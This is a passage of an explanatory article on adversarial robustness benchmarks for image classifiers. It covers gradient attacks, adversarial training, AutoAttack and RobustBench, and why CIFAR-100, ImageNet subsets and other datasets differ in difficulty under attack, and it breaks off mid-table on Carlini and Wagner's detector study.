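# Choosing benchmark datasets of intermediate difficulty for adversarial robustness research

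## Adversarial robustness and the image datasets used to test it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. To measure robustness, researchers train a classifier on one part of a labelled image collection, attack it on the rest and count the errors. Two widely used collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each hold tiny pictures in ten categories, while ImageNet holds more than a million photographs in a thousand categories and requires far more computation. Many researchers therefore use collections between these extremes, hoping to get most of the realism with much less computation.

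### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, a neural network trained on ImageNet. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A human viewer cannot tell the two pictures apart, but GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

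The attacker uses the network's loss to choose the direction of the shift. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors called this one-step attack the fast gradient sign method.

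Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. Each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, but the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Researchers first observed the phenomenon in 2013 and are still working on the theory, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

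### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. They insist on a stated threat model partly because a robustness claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. They distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model and its parameters, from black-box attackers, who can at most send it images and read the outputs. They advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works.

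Researchers usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to an image under a chosen measure of distance. The most common measure, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel at once, and a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Another measure, $\ell_2$, is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

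The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. The right budget depends on the pictures. MNIST digits are close to pure black and white, so people can still read them after very large changes, and Mądry's group used a budget of 0.3 of the full range there. For CIFAR-10 they used 8/255, roughly a tenth of that. Robustness scores on different datasets therefore usually involve attackers of different strength as well as different pictures.

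Real attackers need not respect any such limit and can, for example, rotate a picture. Carlini and his co-authors concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. That seems right, but a good score under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is only weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack.

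Researchers report both clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack used in the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues ask for both because a defence that ruins performance on unaltered images may be useless where attacks are rare.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

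The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples generated afresh during training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by the one-step attack, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. Two control networks, trained with random noise instead, misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

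Mądry and colleagues put the idea in the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the change the attacker adds. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change the threat model allows. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, these are the $\delta$ whose entries are all at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. $L$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, in practice the training set. The outer minimum is the training, a search for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

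Finding the exact inner maximum is out of the question for a network of useful size. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by repeating the one-step attack in smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The altered image after $t$ steps is $x^t$. The term $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its sign, so each pixel moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ then moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) train with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps from a random starting point. Suppose the earlier pixel with value 100 starts at 103.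 If the gradient at that pixel stays positive, its value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

Adversarial training alternates between the two searches. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters on the altered images. By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss for smooth functions, provided the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry's group acknowledge that neural networks violate the theorem's conditions, and they rely on experiments instead. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD. The images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two smallest datasets in common use.

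Robust classification also needs bigger networks, because the decision boundary has to stay clear of a whole box around each point instead of only separating the points. When Mądry's group trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify unperturbed images.

Adversarial training worked with larger networks, but much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the trained network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy against the strongest white-box attack in the study. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The same CIFAR-10 architecture had 95.2% clean accuracy without adversarial training, so the training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 7.9 percentage points.

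### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The 45.8% figure depends on the attack. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing the exact value is NP-hard (believed to be intractable in general) even for single-layer networks.

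A careless or unlucky evaluation can therefore make a useless defence look good, and often has. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of the trouble to PGD. With a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few iterations and further steps add little. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, causes another problem. Multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a thousand changes none of its decisions, but it raises the network's confidence so close to 100% that the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to step in. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again.

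Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, so that rescaling the outputs has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against defences that hide them, and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks.

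Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Carlini's group had already warned that withstanding off-the-shelf attacks with default settings is weak evidence of robustness, and that a defence should be evaluated with an adaptive attack, designed to break that particular defence.

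RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is an attempt to accommodate both views. It tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The maintainers run the test themselves, and when someone finds a stronger attack, they also publish the lower figure. The site ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, which is not always the AutoAttack score. The software also raises a warning when Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2%, a sign that something is blocking the gradients. One flagged model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and to 7.4% under 30 restarts of Square Attack.

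The leaderboard does not accept every defence:

- Classifiers with zero gradients with respect to the image, for example because they round the pixel values first. Gradient-based attacks fail on them, and the alternatives are weaker or need tailoring to each defence.
- Classifiers with random components. Their answer to the same image can vary from run to run, which blurs the attacker's gradients and even makes it unclear what robust accuracy means.
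- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem every time they classify an image. Computing gradients through that loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences mostly make standard attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test measures their robustness reliably. RobustBench makes an exception for models with provable guarantees, according to its package page. Croce and colleagues also acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. The remaining entries are fairly uniform, and at publication the best ones under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets were all variants of PGD adversarial training. Most of the $\ell_\infty$ entries were for CIFAR-10, which had 63 models, compared with 14 for CIFAR-100 and 6 for ImageNet.

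### The four standard datasets

MNIST consists of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits (Krishnamoorthi, LeCun and colleagues, 2024, *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*). It has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, all scaled and centred in advance (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*).

CIFAR-10 contains small colour images from ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but divides them into 100 classes. Each class therefore has 500 training images instead of 5,000. The classes also fall into 20 groups of related things, so a classifier has to tell a maple from an oak and a couch from a chair.

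"Full ImageNet" in this literature means the 1,000-class set from the ImageNet recognition challenge, unchanged since 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use for testing, according to the ImageNet challenge page. The photographs vary in size, but classifiers commonly receive them as 224×224 crops.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images | Common $\ell_\infty$ budget |
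|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32, colour | 100 | 50,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | varies, often cropped to 224×224, colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 4/255 |

At that crop size, one pass through the ImageNet training set involves about 1,250 times as many pixel values as one pass through CIFAR-10.

### The argument for intermediate datasets

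An intermediate dataset is one that researchers choose because it is harder or more realistic than MNIST and CIFAR-10 but cheaper than full ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is one candidate. Others, such as ImageNet-100 and Imagenette, are cut-down versions of ImageNet. The case for using them has four premises:

1. Results on the smallest datasets do not carry over. A defence that does well on MNIST or CIFAR-10 may do badly on large, varied photographs, or lose to a method it had beaten.
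2. Full-scale experiments exceed most research budgets. Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch, which multiplies a bill that is already high for ImageNet.
3. An intermediate dataset keeps the features of full ImageNet that matter for robustness, whichever those turn out to be. Image resolution and the number of classes are obvious candidates.
4. The ranking of methods on an intermediate dataset predicts their ranking at full scale. In other words, the two datasets have high rank agreement: they put the same methods in the same order.

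If all four hold, a researcher without the compute for ImageNet should compare methods on an intermediate dataset and can expect the winner to win at full scale too. The intermediate dataset would be unnecessary if CIFAR-10 results carried over to ImageNet, or if everyone had the compute to use ImageNet. Keeping the right features does not guarantee that a dataset ranks methods correctly, and is not required for it. A subset of ImageNet might preserve all the photographic detail and still rank two closely matched defences in the wrong order, while a dataset of small, crude pictures might happen to rank them correctly. Someone choosing between defences needs the correct ranking, and shared features are mainly a reason to expect one for methods that nobody has yet run on ImageNet.

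## What makes a dataset difficult under attack

A dataset's clean difficulty is how hard its unaltered images are to classify, and its robust difficulty is how hard they are to classify after an attack within a stated budget. A change that raises one can lower the other. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Ding and colleagues used an edge detector to make a second version that contains only outlines. Outlines carry less information, and the clean accuracy of an ordinary network fell from 92.7% to 88.3%. After adversarial training, though, robust accuracy was 86.6% on the outlines and only 65.3% on the original pictures. They conclude that a new benchmark should be "harder in the right way".

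### Headroom on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is nearly solved on clean images but far from solved under attack. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of the clean test images right. As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained that network using 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

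Headroom is the gap between current scores and the best attainable score. CIFAR-10 has at most half a percentage point of headroom on clean images and, if a perfect score is possible, about 26 points under attack.

The second entry on the leaderboard shows how easily a gain of a point or two can turn out to be false. MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network, replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. It raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson's network from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operation is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero and gradient-based attacks lose part of their signal. To get around this, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but replaces the flat operation with a smooth one when computing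 gradients. With BPDA, AutoAttack's two versions of PGD cut the score to 73.10%, below the network's score without MeanSparse.

RobustBench lists another MeanSparse model for CIFAR-10 whose score fell from 72.08% to 68.94% in the same way, while its base network scores 71.07%. The CIFAR-100 MeanSparse model's best known robust accuracy is likewise slightly below that of its base network. In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to improve robustness because the attack was weak.

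The RobustBench record of 73.71% may also no longer be the best result in the field. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers may have done better since without submitting their models.

### Robust accuracy does not follow dataset size

If bigger datasets were always harder under attack, robust accuracy would fall from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet. Bunzel collected the RobustBench scores of 186 defended models and compared these models with ordinary classifiers. The table leaves out 20 CIFAR-10 models that defend against $\ell_2$ attacks.

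| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Defended models | Best ordinary clean accuracy | Mean clean accuracy, defended | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 99.5% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 96.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 91.0% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best ordinary classifiers follow the expected order, but the defended models don't. Their mean robust accuracy is lowest on CIFAR-100, more than 14 points below ImageNet, although ImageNet has ten times as many classes and 25 times as many training images. The best AutoAttack scores in each group are in the same order as the means, at 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 62.12% on ImageNet and 44.78% on CIFAR-100. All three scores come from MeanSparse models, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high.

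Much of this could be an effect of the budget. Attackers on ImageNet may change each pixel value by only half as much as attackers on the CIFAR datasets. The 20 models missing from the table show how much the budget can matter. They were tested on the same CIFAR-10 images and labels as the models in the table, but against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Their mean robust accuracy is 76.4%, 23 points higher than under the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The $\ell_\infty$ budget lets an attacker shift all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, which is a change of length 1.74, about three and a half times as long.

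The averages also cover different mixtures of models. The CIFAR-10 list includes four failed defences with robust accuracies below 2%, and without them the mean would be 55.7%. A fair test of whether ImageNet is easier than CIFAR-100 would require training and attacking the same kinds of network on both datasets at the same perturbation budget. VanillaBench has no ImageNet results at 8/255.

"Intermediate" therefore needs a qualifier. CIFAR-100 lies between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in number of classes and in clean difficulty for the best ordinary models, and it takes much less compute than ImageNet. But judged by published robust accuracy, it is the hardest of the three. A researcher who calls a dataset intermediate in robust difficulty has to say at which perturbation budget, because changing the budget could change the dataset's rank.

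### Pixel values

Robust accuracy depends heavily on how the pixel values are distributed, even when the task, the image size and the budget are held fixed. CIFAR-10 pixels, unlike those of MNIST, take the whole range of values between black and white. Ding and colleagues made each dataset's pixel distribution more like the other's, then trained and tested new networks on each version.

For MNIST they blurred each digit and kept, at every pixel, the brighter of the blurred and original values. This gives the strokes grey borders. For CIFAR-10 they increased the saturation, which here means pushing every pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 towards the nearer end of the range:

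$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + 1}{2}$$

At $p=2$ the image does not change. At $p=16$, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. As $p$ grows without limit, every pixel becomes 0 or 1. People can still recognise the objects at $p=16$, although the colours look extreme.

| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
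| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest blur | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

On MNIST, the strongest blur barely changed the clean accuracy of a normally trained network but cut robust accuracy by 12 points. Saturation had a much larger effect on CIFAR-10, raising robust accuracy by 36 points while lowering the normally trained network's clean accuracy by about two. It also lowered the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 5.5 points, but the attack then reduced that network's accuracy by only another half a point.

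Ding's group measured these figures with PGD, and a stronger attack would probably lower them. They also trained networks with a method that proves an upper bound on the test error rate under any attack within a budget of 0.3. The bound was 3.00% on black-and-white MNIST and 37.70% on ordinary MNIST.

It is less clear why pixel values matter so much. One possible explanation is that an attacker cannot push a pixel below black or above white, so images with pixels near those limits leave less room for attack. But when Ding and colleagues let PGD go outside the range, robust accuracy at saturation level 16 stayed at 79.4%. Another possible explanation is that saturation moves images of different classes further apart. Robustness did correlate with the distance between classes, but distance alone cannot explain it. When the researchers reduced the contrast of black-and-white MNIST until its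 classes were as close together as those of a blurred version, robust accuracy was still 98.5%, compared with 89.6% for the blurred images.

Ding's group also tested a more natural change, brightening and darkening CIFAR-10 pictures as a different camera exposure would. Clean accuracy hardly changed, while robust accuracy varied widely. Two photo collections with the same classes and number of images could therefore differ in robust difficulty just because people took or processed the pictures differently.

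### The number of training images

Robust classification also tends to need more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It did much better on unaltered test images, so the failure to generalise was mostly in robustness. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy was small.

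To see why, Schmidt and colleagues studied two artificial classification problems. In the Gaussian model, each example is a list of $d$ numbers, comparable to the pixels of an image. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an example is its class centre plus random noise:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

The entries of $\theta$ are typically of size 1, and the noise $\sigma$ is a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$, so for large $d$ the noise is much larger than any single entry. A classifier can still do well by combining all the entries. With high probability, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error.

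For 1% robust error under an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the same kind of classifier needs a number of examples $n$ of about

$$n \approx c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $c$ is a constant. (For very small budgets, one example is still enough.) A rough calculation shows where this comes from. The classifier averages the examples, each multiplied by its label, to get a weight for every entry. The weights equal $\theta$ plus leftover noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On an unaltered example, the useful part of the weighted sum is about $d$, and the errors in the weights mostly cancel. As in Goodfellow's linear model, an attacker prevents the cancelling by shifting every entry according to the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ when noise dominates. The classifier survives if $d$ is larger than this, which means that $n$ has to exceed roughly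 $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ up to a constant.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. After seeing $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of the two class centres is a vector $\bar{z}$ and its negative. If no entry of $\bar{z}$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker can subtract $\bar{z}$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one, so that both classes look the same to anyone who has seen only those $n$ examples.

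The Bernoulli model is closer to MNIST. Every entry is either $+1$ or $-1$, and it matches the pattern of its class with a probability slightly above one half. One example is again enough for low clean error, but a linear classifier needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples for low robust error. An attack with $\varepsilon<1$ cannot change the sign of an entry, however. If the classifier first rounds every entry to the nearer of the two values, it undoes the attack completely, and one example is enough for robust classification too.

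MNIST is nearly a problem of this kind. With a budget of 0.3, an attack can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. When Schmidt and colleagues built thresholds into the first layer of an MNIST network, it needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, the thresholds alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. They made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Much of the high robust accuracy on MNIST therefore comes from a shortcut that does not work on colour photographs.

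Experiments on real images mostly support the idea that robustness needs more data. Schmidt's group also used SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and found that clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 variants was still rising when they reached the full training set. On RobustBench, the best WideResNet-70-16 entry without extra data has 57.61% robust accuracy, and one that used 50 million synthetic images has 70.69%, although the training methods differ.

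More training data does not always help. In Ding's experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST variants levelled off at about 27,000 training images, even on blurred versions where it was still well short of perfect. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, a later theoretical analysis that also uses Gaussian and Bernoulli models, identifies conditions under which the gap between robust and standard models keeps growing as data is added. The effect of more data depends on the data distribution and the strength of the attacker.

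### Classes, tasks and resolution

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a fairly direct comparison of the effect of the number of classes, because they have the same image size, number of images and usual perturbation budget. RobustBench lists results on both datasets for the network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), with the same architecture and number of synthetic training images. Its clean accuracy is 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and 75.22% on CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy drops further, from 70.69% to 42.66%. The attack succeeds on about 24% of the images the network otherwise classifies correctly on CIFAR-10, and about 43% on CIFAR-100.

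CIFAR-100 has more classes than CIFAR-10, which gives the attacker more wrong labels to aim for, and many of these are similar to the right one. It also has only a tenth as many real training images per class. Synthetic images do not entirely remove this difference, because the model that generates them has to learn each class from real images. An ImageNet subset with a tenth of the classes has roughly a tenth of the training images, but about as many per class as the full dataset. Having fewer classes should make the subset easier to classify under attack, but having less data overall should make it harder.

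Difficulty under attack can depend on what the labels name as well as on the number of classes. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs in equal parts. They trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object, with ten classes in each case. Under attack, the digit networks lost accuracy more slowly relative to their starting accuracy, for nearly every architecture and training stage. The images were statistically the same, so the labels must have made the difference. The study used only the one-step attack and undefended networks, so it is uncertain whether adversarially trained networks would show the same pattern.

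Resolution is harder to isolate, and theory gives no single answer. Ding and colleagues compare two labelling rules for images made of pure random noise. Under one rule, the label depends on whether one particular pixel is brighter than mid-grey. An attacker can change the label only if that pixel is already within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold, which happens for a share $2\varepsilon$ of the images, or 6.3% at a budget of 8/255. The resolution makes no difference. Under the other rule, the label depends on whether the average of all $d$ pixel values is above one half. For random noise this average is almost always very close to one half, so a tiny shift of every pixel flips most labels. The share of vulnerable images is at least

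$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

For a CIFAR-sized image with $d=3{,}072$ and a budget of 8/255, this comes to 91.7%. For a 224×224 colour image, it rises to 99.3% because of the extra pixels, even though the budget is halved to 4/255. Perfect clean accuracy is possible under both rules.

The Gaussian model gives a similar result for the amount of data needed. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ by seven, and halving the budget divides $\varepsilon^2$ by four, so the number of examples still rises by a factor of 1.75. These figures are at best a rough guide to photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually alike. But they suggest that going from a budget of 8/255 on small images to 4/255 on large ones does not simply halve the attacker's strength.

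### Differences between images in the same dataset

Robust difficulty also varies between images. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, using search terms for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three networks trained on ImageNet all classified 434,337 of them correctly. The researchers then attacked these images with PGD at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Only 15,554 (3.6%) were still classified correctly by all three networks.

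Pestana's group named this collection ImageNet-R, with R for robust. It is unrelated to the better-known ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

The researchers selected images that resisted attacks on the three networks, so those networks' high accuracy on them is expected. VGG is a better test because it played no part in the selection. Under the same attack, it classified 54% of the selected images correctly, compared with less than 1% of randomly chosen ImageNet images. Some photographs are evidently hard to attack on many different networks. Texture seems to be part of the reason, since images whose neighbouring pixels differ less in brightness were more likely to be in the robust group. However, all the networks were undefended, and other images might be easy for adversarially trained ones.

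Someone who assembles a small test set from ImageNet could therefore make a defence look much better than it is, on purpose or by accident. Pestana and colleagues propose three scores to detect this: the share of images that keep their label under a given attack, the smallest budget at which a chosen share of images fails, and the share that a given defence recovers. Each score depends on the network and the attack, so it is comparable across datasets only when both stay the same.

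Selecting images at random seems fairly safe. On three random ImageNet subsets of 5,000 images each, VGG's accuracy under the one-step attack at a budget of 0.01 was 4.1%, 4.0% and 4.7%. Choosing whole classes is riskier, because the images that resist attack are unevenly spread across classes. Of the 1,000 classes, 396 had none of the 15,554 resistant images, and the median class had seven.

### A ceiling set by the labels

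Bartoldson and colleagues used two methods to conclude that perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be impossible, because the attack can change some pictures so much that the original label no longer fits.

They first trained networks of many sizes on synthetic CIFAR-10 datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one of their formulas is

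$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the test set, $N$ the number of network parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains. This remaining loss corresponds to an accuracy limit of about 90%. This estimate is a long extrapolation from networks that score far lower, and it applies to one family of architectures and one training method. Even approaching the limit would take an impractical amount of computation.

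They then had three people and the language model GPT-4 classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. On average, the people got about 64% right. Assuming they would also get the other 7,371 attacked images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the limit from the formula.

This is a small study. All three participants belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack also didn't cause all of the human errors. On the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 images, the participants did about 25% better but still got more than a tenth wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images to be invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly show the labelled object, which would put the ceiling nearer 93%. In 39% of the invalid images,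 the network and most of the participants gave the same wrong answer.

The highest score that anyone can reach under the present rules may also fall as defences improve. Earlier research that Bartoldson's group cites found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones, so better defences could cause the attack to produce even more invalid images.

With a ceiling of about 90%, the headroom on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 26 points to about 17. Removing the 727 invalid images gives nearly the same headroom, because the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues did not estimate a ceiling for any other dataset. CIFAR-100 has the same tiny images and the same budget but many more classes that are easy to confuse, so its ceiling could well be lower, and some of its apparently large headroom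 may not exist.

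## Why results on the smallest datasets can mislead

### Representative of what

A dataset is representative only of particular tasks. MNIST closely represents the task of reading neatly centred digits, so someone building a machine just for that could reasonably test it on MNIST alone. But a defence's results on MNIST or CIFAR-10 can mislead researchers who use them to draw conclusions about other kinds of images.

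Which other pictures matter depends on why someone runs the test. Carlini and colleagues list several common reasons for evaluating a defence. One is to protect a system from attackers. The target is then that system and the pictures it will receive, and even full ImageNet may be a poor substitute. Another reason is to measure how far machines are from human ability. Handwritten digits are a fair test of that, because people read altered digits easily. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish research on real security holes from research that tries to understand adversarial examples, and ask authors to say which they are doing. In the argument for intermediate datasets, the target is full ImageNet.

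Exact scores rarely carry over from small images to large ones, because the perturbation budgets differ as well as the images. The first premise is mainly about whether a defence that works on small images also works on large ones.

### Ten detectors on two datasets

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) provides the classic evidence that results on the smallest datasets do not carry over to others. It examines ten detectors from seven papers. A detector flags an adversarial image so that the system can reject it, rather than trying to classify it correctly.

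Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change, measured by its Euclidean length, that makes the network give a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

$x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered image, and $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$. The loss $\ell$ falls as the score for $t$ rises relative to the others, until it exceeds them all by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between causing a misclassification and keeping the change small.

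They first ran this attack without knowledge of the detector. They then ran it with full knowledge of the detector, usually by adding the detector's output to the attack's loss. For this second attack, they report the average distortion, meaning the length of the change to the image. Fooling an undefended MNIST network takes an average distortion of 2.05, and a useful detector should raise this until people can see the change.

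None of the ten detectors withstood the informed attacker, but several looked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the image | Flags images from an unaware attacker | No detectable difference between altered and ordinary images |
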